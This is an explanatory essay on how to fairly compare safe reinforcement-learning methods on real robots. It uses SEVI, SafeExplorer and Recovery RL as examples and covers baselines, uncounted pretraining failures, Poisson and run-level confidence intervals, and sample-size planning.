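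SERL is a software package for learning on real robots. SEVI uses SERL's learner, so SERL is the baseline without the safety component. SEVI had 73 per cent fewer unsafe events than SERL and a higher success rate.

The last three methods in the table share one recovery policy and differ only in what triggers it, so their results show how much each change to the trigger contributed. Replacing the conventional critic with SEVI's, while still using only the risk estimate, reduced the count from 35 to 32. Adding the uncertainty trigger, which makes the arm also hand over control in unfamiliar situations, reduced it to 15. This addition accounted for 17 of the 20 events that SEVI avoided relative to the SQRL-style baseline.

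Another possible explanation is that SEVI is simply more cautious. It intervenes when either number is high, so with the same critic and risk threshold it rejects every action that the risk-only version would reject, and some others too. A risk-only version with a lower threshold would also intervene more often, so the researchers could separate the two explanations by lowering that threshold until both versions intervened equally often, then comparing the counts. SEVI's higher success rate suggests that it wasn't just holding the arm back, but this comparison would be stronger evidence.

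Shithil and Liu tested a version triggered by uncertainty alone. Across their three tasks, SEVI had 31 per cent fewer unsafe events than this version and 24 per cent fewer than the risk-only version. These totals mostly reflect the two simulated tasks, where 594 of the risk-only version's 626 unsafe events occurred.

Comparing methods that share a recovery policy does not show how much that policy contributes. The count fell from 56 with SERL to 35 with the SQRL-style baseline, but the baseline added both a critic and a recovery policy. A seventh method that drew another action from the learning policy whenever the critic rejected one would have separated their effects.

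SAC-C may be the most informative baseline here. With a penalty and no recovery policy, it had 37 unsafe events, 2 more than the SQRL-style method. With three sessions each, that difference could easily be chance. Someone who compared the SQRL-style method only with SERL would have credited the recovery system with avoiding 21 events per session, but a penalty achieves nearly the same reduction without 200 recovery demonstrations. In the two simulated tasks, the SQRL-style method beat the penalty more clearly, with 220 events against 281 and 358 against 410. A team that tested the penalty only in simulation might have dropped it before trying it on the real arm.

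### What has to be equal

*Prior data* is whatever a method receives before the counted training run. SEVI's learner started with 50 successful demonstrations of the task. Shithil and Liu write that the baselines had the same observations, actions, rewards and interaction time. Demonstrations are not in that list, so it is unclear whether SAC and SAC-C had them. If they didn't, the demonstrations could account for some of the difference between those methods and SEVI.

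SEVI also had 200 recovery demonstrations and some recorded failures, which SERL could not use. The comparison would be fairer if each method received the same amount of human time. For example, SERL could have received 200 more demonstrations of the task, which might have made it succeed sooner and so fail less.

Action limits need to be equal because they can change the failure count even when learning stays the same. To reduce motor wear, Ha and colleagues filtered fast movements out of the Minitaur's commands. If only one of two methods had such a filter, the comparison would partly measure the filter's effect. In Bohlinger and Peters' simulations of the T1 humanoid, changing only the joint stiffness changed the number of falls almost sixfold.

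Tuning effort is harder to equalise, since researchers spend more time on their own method. *SafeExplorer* chose the value of one setting in its method after comparing fall counts. In that comparison, the chosen value led to 33 falls on HalfCheetah, and a value ten times as large led to 142. In the main results, the baselines ran with shared or default settings. However, the two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, had automatic scaling of observations and rewards, which the study's method lacked.

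The team later tuned the two baselines that use its recovery policy, trying three values of one setting for each. On HalfCheetah, giving the learning policy twice as much room before the recovery policy took over cut the adapted Recovery RL's falls from 2852 to 1557 and more than doubled its reward. On Go1, tripling the penalty in the other baseline cut its falls from 4573 to 2314. Neither baseline came close to the study's method on falls and reward together, so the overall conclusion holds. But trying three values was enough to roughly halve a baseline's falls, so a twofold advantage over an untuned baseline is weak evidence.

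Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method, but in an order that favours their own, Recovery RL. They first chose the safety critic settings that worked best for Recovery RL, then used the same settings for the other methods that have a critic. They then tuned the penalty weight of most of the competing methods separately. Using the same critic settings throughout isolates how each method uses the critic, but a competing method might have done better with a critic tuned for it.

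The comparison also needs either equal exposure or equal performance. Shithil and Liu used equal exposure, with three hours per session. In one pair of runs that they show over time, SEVI took 7.6 seconds per task cycle near the end and the SQRL-style baseline took 11.4. At those speeds, SEVI could make 50 per cent more attempts per hour, so it would compare even better on a count per attempt than on a count per hour.

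Comparing methods at equal performance means counting the events until each method reaches the same success rate. SEVI, SERL and SAC-C could be compared this way at 70 per cent, which their average success rates reached, but not at 83 per cent, because no baseline averaged more than 71 per cent. If researchers can publish only one of the two comparisons, equal exposure is the better choice because it includes every run. If they also publish a success curve for each method, readers can estimate the equal-performance comparison.

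The final tests should also take place under the same conditions. Shithil and Liu don't say whether the recovery policy stayed available during the 50 test attempts. If it did, the 83 per cent describes the whole system and not the learned policy alone. *SafeExplorer* tested the learned policy alone by switching the recovery policy off after training. On Ant, the final policy still earned a reward of 3124 and fell 90 times in the evaluation, while PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. On Go1, it earned less without the recovery policy, so the good result there depends partly on the recovery policy.

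Researchers can also reduce the influence of luck by matching the conditions attempt by attempt. Joy did this in simulation, comparing a language model and a fixed script as planners for an arm that moves blocks. Both planners faced the same starting positions, random draws and faults. Across 60 matched pairs of episodes, both succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27. When a fault made the gripper slip, it slipped in the same episodes for both.

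Over all 75 pairs, however, the script succeeded in 64 per cent of episodes and the language model in 44 per cent. The whole difference comes from 15 pairs in which the fault corrupted the planner's text output. The script produces no text, so the fault could not affect it. Two methods can therefore be given nominally the same test when only one is exposed to the hazard. On a real robot, a team can't repeat the random draws, but it can use the same list of starting positions for every method and alternate the methods from day to day, so that wear doesn't put the last method tested at a disadvantage.

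### Why baselines go missing on hardware

Training Shithil and Liu's six methods on the arm took 54 hours and produced about 670 unsafe events, only 45 of them with SEVI. Most teams run fewer baselines, or none.

Ha and colleagues compared fall counts only in simulation, which they explain let them collect a large amount of data without damaging the robot. The physical Minitaur never trained without the safety constraint, so the reduction from over 100 falls to about 40 is a simulated result, even though the paper's title refers to the real world.

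Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with six other methods in simulation, with ten runs each. They then tested it on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. On the robot they compared it with only two of the six, soft actor-critic without constraints and a Lagrangian method that penalises the critic's risk estimate, with three runs each. Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than either. But they did not test the fixed penalty on the robot, although they had praised its efficacy. The threefold improvement they claim over the next best method on hardware is therefore relative only to the better of two baselines.

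The usual defence is that running a method known to be unsafe damages a robot needlessly. If simulation already shows that unconstrained learning causes many more falls, a team might break a gearbox just to confirm that result. This argument is reasonable when each event causes serious damage. A large humanoid could need days of repair after one bad fall, and 56 of them would end most projects.

This argument is weaker when unsafe events do little damage, as is probably the case when a robot presses a USB connector too hard. It also assumes that simulation reproduces the size of the difference between methods. On Shithil and Liu's two simulated tasks, SEVI had 30 and 13 per cent fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style baseline, while on the real arm it had 57 per cent fewer. The tasks differ, so this is not a direct test of simulation, but nobody could have predicted the 57 per cent from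 the simulated results. In Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues' insertion study, the controller with fewer collisions in simulation had more on the real arm.

There are several cheaper ways to run a baseline:

| Option | Main benefit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A short run | Limits the damage | Misses the benefit of learning faster |
| A padded robot or slack harness | Makes each fall less harmful | Can change how the robot moves |
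| A virtual hazard | Makes violations harmless | Leaves out the physics of contact |
| A matched simulation | Allows many runs | May get the size of the difference wrong |

A short run can show that a baseline is dangerous early on, but not how many times the robot would fall before learning the task. In Bohlinger and Peters' results for the simulated G1, the version with more falls in total had slightly fewer per hour before the robot could walk, so it would have looked a little safer if both had stopped after ten minutes.

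Both methods must use the same padding, preferably on the robot rather than the floor. Ha and colleagues note that a policy the Minitaur learned on flat ground could not walk on a mattress. A harness should hang loose until the robot is clearly falling, because a tight one would hold up a robot that can't balance.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran an experiment with a virtual hazard, though they don't present it as a way to protect hardware. The surgical robot had to reach a target while keeping its tip out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. Entering the zone counted as a violation, but there was nothing there for the robot to hit. With this set-up, a team could run all six baselines on the real robot, with its real delays and imprecise cables, at little risk. This seems the best option when the unsafe event depends on position, but it doesn't work for falls or excess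 force.

Matched simulation is most convincing when researchers check it against the robot. They can run the new method in both, and if the two counts are close, the simulated count for the baseline becomes more believable. Ha and colleagues did this for one kind of event. The number of times the robot left a simulated 5 by 2 metre area matched the number on hardware. They could have done the same for falls if they had counted the real robot's falls.

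If even these options are too expensive, the team can still publish its own count of unsafe events, but it should not describe that count as a reduction.

### Failures before the count begins

Many safe-learning methods need examples of failure, or a recovery policy that had to learn by failing. These failures happen before the counted training run, so they usually don't appear in the reported results.

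*SafeExplorer* is open about them. Its recovery policies fell 168 times on HalfCheetah, 17,723 times on Ant and 5469 times on Go1 while they were learning to stabilise the simulated robots. If $B$ is the number of falls in a baseline run, $M$ the number in a run with the new method, $P$ the number of pretraining falls and $n$ the number of runs that share the recovery policy, the reduction in falls is

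$$R(n)=\frac{B}{M+P/n}$$

For Ant and a single run, this is 37,600 divided by 18,589, or 2.0. These are the reductions compared with PPO for different amounts of sharing:

| Simulated robot | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 40 runs | Pretraining ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 55 | 121 | 200 | 255 |
| Ant | 2.0 | 5.6 | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Go1 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 13 | 18 | 21 |

*SafeExplorer* gives the results for 1 and 40 runs, and the other two columns follow from the formula. In the study, 40 runs used a recovery policy, including baselines and partial versions of the method. A research group that compares many algorithms on one robot might reach that number. A laboratory that wants one robot to learn one gait will use the recovery policy once, so the one-run result applies, which is a reduction of 2.0 on Ant. Reuse also depends on the robot staying the same, since a heavier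 battery or a worn joint could mean retraining the recovery policy.

Even the single-run figures leave out part of pretraining. The team trained the Ant recovery policy for 3 million steps but used the version saved after 2 million, a choice it could make only after training further. Counting all of pretraining lowers the reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6.

Falls during pretraining matter more in a comparison with methods that don't need a recovery policy. On Ant, CPO fell 838 times with no pretraining. The study's method fell 866 times, plus 17,723 times while training the recovery policy, for a total about 22 times CPO's in a single run. Even if the recovery policy were reused across many runs, the method would still fall slightly more often than CPO, though it earned more than twice the reward. On Go1, the safest earlier method used the same recovery policy, so both totals include the same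 5,469 pretraining falls. Counting them reduces the advantage of the study's method from 2.1 times to about 1.1 times.

*SafeExplorer* responds that pretraining moves the falls into a phase where failures are "cheap and controlled", either in simulation or, on a real robot, in a protective rig. No real robot falls during pretraining in simulation, so a count of physical damage should exclude it. The claim then depends on whether a recovery policy trained in simulation works on the real robot, which this study did not test. Any baseline should also be allowed to pretrain in the same simulator, since a robot that can already nearly walk will fall less under any method.

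A rig is a weaker answer because it makes each fall less harmful, but someone or something still has to reset the robot after each of the 17,723 falls. At the Minitaur's 12 seconds per reset, the resets alone would take 59 hours. The pretraining also starts each episode in a random and often awkward pose, which is easy to set up in a simulator but laborious on a robot.

A fair way to account for the rig is to give each controlled fall a smaller weight than an ordinary one. If a controlled fall does a tenth of the damage, the Ant reduction is about 14 for a single run, the same as if ten runs had shared the recovery policy with each controlled fall counted in full. The weight is a guess unless the team has repair records, so the team should publish both counts and let readers choose their own weight.

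### Charging SEVI for its failures

The same test applies to SEVI. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds for each task using 100 recorded attempts, 50 of which were failures. They do not say outright that the 50 failures in the USB task took place on the robot, but they almost certainly did. The task exists only on the real arm, and people assigned the safety labels for hardware by marking the recordings.

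Suppose each failed attempt contained one unsafe event. The other two methods with a recovery policy also need a risk threshold, so it seems fair to add the same 50 unsafe events to their counts. SERL, SAC and SAC-C have no threshold, so their counts stay the same.

| Method | Published count | 50 failures charged to one session | 50 failures spread over three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 56 | 56 | 56 |
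| SAC | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| SAC-C | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| SQRL-style | 35 | 85 | 52 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 | 82 | 49 |
| SEVI | 15 | 65 | 32 |

For a laboratory that plans a single session, SEVI drops from first place to fourth, and the simple penalty becomes the safest choice. When the 50 failures are spread over the three sessions that Shithil and Liu ran, SEVI is first again, but with only 5 fewer events per session than the penalty. If the 50 failures were counted against SEVI alone, it would be last after one session and tied with its risk-only version after three.

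A team can also calculate how many sessions it needs to offset the pretraining failures by dividing their number by the number of events avoided per session. SEVI has 41 fewer events per session than SERL, so it offsets 50 pretraining failures during the second session. It has 22 fewer than SAC-C, so in that comparison it offsets them during the third.

SEVI probably needed more than 50 recorded failures, because that number covers only the ones used to set the thresholds. The critic also had to learn from recorded failures, and these must have been different ones, because the threshold recordings were held back from its training. Shithil and Liu don't report how many the critic learned from in the main USB experiment. For a separate analysis of the uncertainty estimate, they recorded 250 more failures on the real task, in which the arm got stuck between two ports. They used 200 to train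 versions of the critic and 50 to test them. If the critic in the main experiment also needed 200, adding the 50 for the thresholds would bring SEVI's total to 250, and it would need 12 sessions to overtake the penalty.

SEVI had the highest success rate by a wide margin. People may have produced the failures during preparation gently and under close supervision, and a factory that retrains the same arm every month would soon avoid more failures than the preparation required. But "57 per cent fewer unsafe events" describes only the sessions after preparation, so a reader planning a first session also needs the number of failures during preparation.

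### Deliberate violations

Recovery RL's preparation includes deliberate violations. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly started the tip at a random position and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They recorded 6000 steps, 649 of which contain a violation. These represent 649 separate collisions if each drive ended at first contact, but fewer if the tip kept pressing against the obstacle.

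Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method both learned from this same recording, so adding its violations to their counts would not change which of the two is safer. It would change only how they compare with unconstrained learning, which had no safety critic and so needed no recorded violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a person can supervise such violations, which is better than letting the robot discover them in an uncontrolled way. They add that the data could come from earlier tasks. In that case the violations have already happened, and including them in the new method's total would count them twice.

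A simulated block-lifting task in Recovery RL suggests that a team could cause far fewer violations when recording data for the method. The standard recording for that task had 20,000 steps, including 363 with violations. Recovery RL still did well with only 1000 steps, which would include about 18 violations at the same proportion. It did much worse with no recording. It would therefore be worth checking in simulation how many violations the method needs before making a real robot collide deliberately hundreds of times.

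### Tuning runs and discarded pilots

Comparisons should also count failures during tuning. Shithil and Liu's tests of other thresholds included the USB task, so the real arm may have had further unsafe events that their counts leave out. Thananjeyan and colleagues list the final settings for the surgical robot but don't say how many violations occurred while finding them. The *SafeExplorer* team trained two recovery policies for a fourth simulated robot, with 586 and 1027 falls. The best configuration used only the second policy, but on hardware the robot would have taken the falls from training both.

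The best remedy is to keep a running total of the robot's safety events from the first day of the project, and to label each event as pretraining, tuning, baseline or counted run. The published comparison can still use only the counted runs. Another laboratory can use the total to estimate how many events to expect if it developed the method itself, and the labels to estimate how many to expect if it reused the method.

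*Discarded pilots* are early runs that a team leaves out of its results. A broken camera, for example, is a good reason to leave a run out, but the decision is risky when the team already knows how the run went. Suppose a method has 12, 15, 18 and 60 unsafe events in four sessions, and the team drops the last session because a cable came loose. The average falls from 26 to 15. The loose cable may have caused the unsafe events, or the robot's violent movements may have pulled it loose.

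Joy's study of the simulated arm has the clearest account of discarded attempts, although it involves no reinforcement learning. Before the final 150 episodes, Joy made 169 pilot attempts and later audited all of them:

| Pilot attempts | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network or software error with an online language model | 70 | Stopped before the simulation began |
| Exceeded the usage quota of the same model | 26 | Stopped before the simulation began |
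| Ended with no steps | 3 | Stopped before the simulation began |
| Completed with a local language model | 70 | 20 successes |

The 99 failed attempts never moved the arm, so leaving them out can't have hidden an accident. The 70 completed episodes are also separate from the final results, but for these the audit is less useful for safety because it counts successes and not safety incidents. A similar table for a real robot would need the number of incidents and the hours of operation in each row, along with the reason for every exclusion. If the team lists the permitted reasons before training starts, the incident count can't influence whether a loose cable justifies an exclusion.

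## Drawing conclusions from few runs and rare events

Shithil and Liu report an average of 15 unsafe events per session with SEVI and 35 with the SQRL-style baseline, each from only three sessions. If they trained the same arm again with the same methods, they would get different counts, so part of the gap could be luck. To estimate how much, a researcher needs a model of how such counts vary.

### The Poisson model

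The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of exactly $k$ events in $H$ hours is then

$$P(N=k)=\frac{(\lambda H)^k e^{-\lambda H}}{k!}$$

The average count is $\lambda H$, and the standard deviation is the square root of that average. If a robot falls 16 times per session on average, the standard deviation is 4, and about three quarters of its sessions have between 12 and 20 falls.

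In practice the researcher knows the count and wants the rate. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from a low rate $\lambda_L$, at which a count of $k$ or more would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, to a high rate $\lambda_U$, at which a count of $k$ or fewer would be equally unlikely:

$$P(N\ge k\mid\lambda_L)=0.025,\qquad P(N\le k\mid\lambda_U)=0.025$$

*Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* applies this method to relapses in neurological diseases, with patient-years in place of robot hours. These are the intervals for some counts that matter here:

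| Events counted | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 15 | 8.4 to 24.7 |
| 45 | 32.8 to 60.2 |
| 105 | 85.9 to 127.1 |

A rate estimated from only a few events is very uncertain. On flat ground, Ha and colleagues' Minitaur needed two manual resets in about four and a half hours, or 0.44 an hour. The 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.05 to 1.6 an hour, which is anywhere from one reset every 19 hours to one every 37 minutes.

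### What a clean record shows

If a robot runs for $H$ hours without an unsafe event, the rate could still be well above zero. Under the Poisson model, the chance of a clean record is $e^{-\lambda H}$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$e^{-\lambda H}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{H}\approx\frac{3}{H}$$

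This is the *rule of three*. It appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies still use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the limit at 99 per cent confidence, which is 4.6 divided by $H$. (The table above has 3.7 for zero events because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at the upper end.)

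If a robot runs for three hours without a safety event, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its event rate is below about one per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without an event, or about 474 hours if one event occurs. The robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of one event per 500 hours, it would complete 300 hours without an event only 55 per cent of the time.

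The calculation is invalid if the period without events is chosen after seeing the results. Two of the Minitaur's three runs on flat ground needed no resets and lasted about three hours in total, but a report can't use them alone to claim a rate below one reset an hour, because that leaves out the third run, which needed two.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers checked for them, and how many people they studied and for how long. Both questions apply to robots. If a sensor detects only half of all collisions, 300 hours without a detection show that the collision rate is below one per 50 hours, rather than below one per 100.

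The rule is also hard to apply to hours of training, because the policy keeps changing. Three clean hours at the start, when a recovery policy may be doing much of the work, say little about later hours in which the learning policy has more freedom. For a claim about training, it is safer to count whole runs. If each run has a chance $p$ of containing a violation, and $n$ independent runs were all clean, the upper limit is

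$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean training runs | Highest compatible share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A paper that reports zero violations in five runs has therefore not ruled out a method that fails in two runs out of five.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

A mathematical guarantee of safety depends on the proof's assumptions about the robot, not on the number of clean hours. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the cost budget, the cautious policy takes over at once.

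They prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the robot responds smoothly to commands, with known limits on how sharply its response changes, that its true behavior lies within the learned model's error margins, and that the cautious policy is safe. A laboratory can check some of these assumptions, but it cannot prove them for a physical machine. However, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about how the robot behaves.

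SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, draws many possible models of the robot and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter budget in all of them. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the real robot. The proof can require a large number of models, though Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice. They may well be right, but this is an empirical finding that the proof does not cover.

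Both papers tested their methods on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres. For these tests, they replaced the models in their proofs with groups of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. The proofs therefore don't cover the car results, which are experimental evidence from five runs with SOOPER and three with SBSRL. Both papers report that the method met its safety constraint throughout learning, but they plot the average cost with its standard error, which does not show whether every run stayed within the budget. Even if every run did, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of runs that would exceed the budget would be 45 per cent for SOOPER and 63 per cent for SBSRL.

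A robot can also meet the constraint and still have collisions. The guarantees limit expected cost, and in the SBSRL experiment the cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, so a light collision can stay within the limit.

### SEVI event by event

SEVI has no guarantee, so the only evidence for it is the counts of unsafe events. Over three three-hour sessions per method, there were about 45 unsafe events with SEVI and 105 with the SQRL-style baseline. Under the Poisson model, the rates are 5.0 an hour (interval 3.6 to 6.7) for SEVI and 11.7 an hour (9.5 to 14.1) for the baseline.

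To compare the two, a researcher can divide one rate by the other. Because the exposure is equal, the hours cancel, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the *rate ratio* is

$$\frac{45}{105}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{105}}\right)$$

This gives a ratio of 0.43, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.61. If the model holds, SEVI reduced the rate by between 39 and 70 per cent. An exact interval would differ little with this many events. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* compares five methods for a similar ratio and finds that their intervals have nearly the same width once the total reaches 60 cases. With fewer events, the exact interval is noticeably wider and is the safer choice.

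The Poisson model probably does not hold during learning, because each failure becomes training data and changes what the robot does next, so events are not independent. Learning also changes the event rate, but this alone matters little. If events were independent, the total for a run would still follow a Poisson distribution as the rate dropped, and the interval would describe the average rate over that training schedule.

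Events also come in bursts. One bad policy update might make the arm hit the board three times before the next update corrects it. Deaths from injuries also cluster, since one crash can kill several people. *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* models both the clusters and their sizes. If all the events in the SEVI comparison had come in threes, there would have been only 15 and 35 independent incidents, and the interval for the ratio would widen to 0.23 to 0.78.

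The most serious problem is that training runs differ in ways the Poisson model leaves out. In *SafeExplorer*'s simulations, the adapted Recovery RL trained the Go1 ten times with the same settings. The safest run had 523 falls and the worst had 6916. If someone treated these two runs as two different methods, the formula above would give a ratio of 13 with a narrow interval, from 12 to 14.5, and they would wrongly conclude that the methods differ.

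### SEVI run by run

To avoid this error, researchers can treat each training run as a single observation. Events in the same run share random starting weights, early experiences and often an operator, so they are not independent evidence about the method. A laboratory wants to know how the next run will go, and it can learn how much runs vary only by comparing several of them.

SEVI's three sessions had an average of 15 events with a standard deviation of 4, and the baseline's had 35 with a standard deviation of 3. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts, gives this 95 per cent interval for the difference:

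$$20\pm2.87\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{3}+\frac{3^2}{3}}\approx 20\pm 8.3$$

SEVI therefore had between 12 and 28 fewer events per session. The multiplier is 2.87 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. The equivalent interval for the ratio is about 0.24 to 0.78, much wider than the 0.30 to 0.61 from pooling the events. Both analyses favour SEVI, but the run-based one is the safer inference about the method, and it leaves open whether SEVI removes a quarter of the events or three quarters. (Like the published counts, it leaves out failures during preparation.)

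The same calculation can show that a comparison is uninformative. For example, the SQRL-style baseline had 2 fewer events per session than the simple penalty, SAC-C, but the interval ran from about 14 fewer to 10 more.

Even the run-based interval assumes that session counts roughly follow a bell curve. Three runs are too few to confirm this, and they give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the bell curve is right, a measured value of 4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2 to 25.

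A *permutation test* does not assume a bell curve. The published averages and standard deviations imply that each of the three SEVI sessions had fewer events than any of the three baseline sessions. There are 20 ways to divide six sessions into two groups of three, and only two of them completely separate the low counts from the high ones. If the methods were equally safe, a complete separation would happen by chance 10 per cent of the time. That is the lowest probability the test can give with three runs per method, however large the gap. With four runs each, there are 70 ways, and the probability falls to 3 per cent. A team that wants to pass the conventional 5 per cent threshold without assuming a bell curve therefore needs at least four runs per method.

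### A few disastrous runs

A normal distribution can fit fall counts very badly. *SafeExplorer* describes these counts as heavy-tailed across runs, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest. All its data come from simulation, but it has ten runs for most methods, more than hardware studies usually have.

On HalfCheetah, the adapted Recovery RL averaged 2852 falls over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4883. Under the Poisson model, it would be about 53. Since a count can't be negative, a standard deviation this much larger than the average means a few very high counts are pulling the average up. For example, nine runs with about 1300 falls and one with about 16,700 would produce these figures. Another ten runs at the same default settings averaged 1298 falls, less than half as many.

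On Go1, the researchers also tested the same baseline with the recovery policy set to take over from the learning policy earlier. The average number of falls rose from 1335 over the first three runs to 1566 over ten, and the standard deviation rose from 761 to 1033. The change is well within the noise, but one would expect a rise, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually misses the rare disasters and so tends to make a method look safer than it is.

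Ten runs were still too few to settle the comparison with the study's own method, which averaged 830 falls. *SafeExplorer* reports a p-value of 0.16 and calls the result unresolved, although a Welch test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value closer to 0.05.

### Averages, medians and plots

When one run can dominate the average, researchers often report the *median* (the middle value) or the *interquartile mean* (the average of the middle half of the runs). Suppose ten runs have 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 860 falls. The average is 100 and the median is 15.5. The interquartile mean is 16 if the software drops two runs from each end, as it commonly does with ten runs.

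The median and the interquartile mean describe a typical run well, and they change less than the average when someone repeats the experiment. They are risky as safety measures because neither would change if the worst run had 86,000 falls. A second method with 40 falls in every run would have a worse median than the first but would cause less than half the damage over ten runs. A laboratory planning repairs should use the average, and anyone deciding whether to risk an expensive robot should look at the worst run.

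A *bootstrap interval* shows how uncertain any of these summaries is. A program draws ten runs at random from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. *SafeExplorer* gives such intervals for its reductions in falls compared with PPO. Falls dropped by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah (interval 148 to 491), 43 on Ant (27 to 79) and 21 on Go1 (18 to 25). The interval is narrowest on Go1, where the runs were more alike.

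The bootstrap resamples only the observed runs, so it cannot account for a disaster that did not occur in them. This makes it unreliable with very few runs. With three runs, the 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the median is the range from the lowest count to the highest. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median one time in four, so this interval contains the true median only 75 per cent of the time.

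With so few runs, it is better to plot each one as a separate dot. This takes no more space than a bar with an error bar, and it shows readers whether an average of 100 comes from ten similar runs or mostly from one run with a very high count. If the counts range from tens to thousands, a logarithmic axis keeps the small ones visible.

### How many runs and how many hours

A team can estimate before training how much data it needs. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole villages or clinics to a treatment, because people in one village resemble each other just as events in one run do. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for event rates, which *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* attributes to Hayes and Bennett (1999). With a training run in place of a village, the number of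 runs per method is

$$c=1+(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)/y+k^2(\lambda_0^2+\lambda_1^2)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the expected hourly rates with the baseline and the new method, and $y$ is the number of hours per run. The two constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. The symbol $k$ is the *coefficient of variation* between runs, meaning the standard deviation of their underlying rates divided by the average rate. From a set of pilot runs with an average count $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, a team can estimate it as

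$$k^2\approx\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2-\frac{1}{m}$$

The subtraction removes the variation expected under a Poisson model. If the result is negative, the pilot runs show no extra variation, but a cautious team would still plan for some.

Suppose a team expects 12 unsafe events an hour with the baseline and wants to detect a reduction to 6. The table gives the number of runs per method and the total robot time for both methods:

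| Variation between runs ($k$) | 3-hour runs | Total hours | 12-hour runs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 78 | 12 | 288 |
| 1 | 42 | 252 | 41 | 984 |

Longer runs hardly help when events are this frequent, because the uncertainty comes mostly from differences between runs. The size of those differences, measured by $k$, matters far more. In *SafeExplorer*'s simulations, $k$ was about 0.26 for the study's own method on Go1, 1.0 for the adapted Recovery RL on the same robot at its default setting, and 1.7 for the adapted Recovery RL on HalfCheetah. A team that assumes a $k$ of 0.25 when it is actually 1 would need eight times as many runs as it planned.

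For rare events, the number of runs needed also depends on how long each run lasts. To detect a reduction from 0.2 events an hour to 0.1 with $k$ at 0.5, a team needs 90 three-hour runs per method or 31 twelve-hour runs. Few laboratories could do either. They could instead count a milder and more frequent event, such as force above half the limit, if they have evidence that it predicts the serious one. Otherwise they can publish the count with its interval and make no claim about which method is safer.

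The formula is least reliable when it gives a very small number, so four runs per method is a sensible minimum whatever it gives. Each run should last as long as the team intends to train, since extra uneventful hours at the end add little information about the dangerous period.

### Stopping a comparison early

An ordinary significance test produces too many false positives if researchers try to save expensive robot time by testing after each run and stopping once the difference is significant. If two methods are equally safe and a researcher applies a 5 per cent test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent.

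*Sequential tests* allow for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one called N-SCORE for comparing finished robot policies, which researchers often test in only 10 to 60 trials. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1. After the $n$-th trial of each policy, the test updates a running measure of evidence that starts at 1:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right]$$

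Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and old policies, and $\xi_n$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. The researcher declares the new policy better when the evidence $X_n$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, $X_n$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it.

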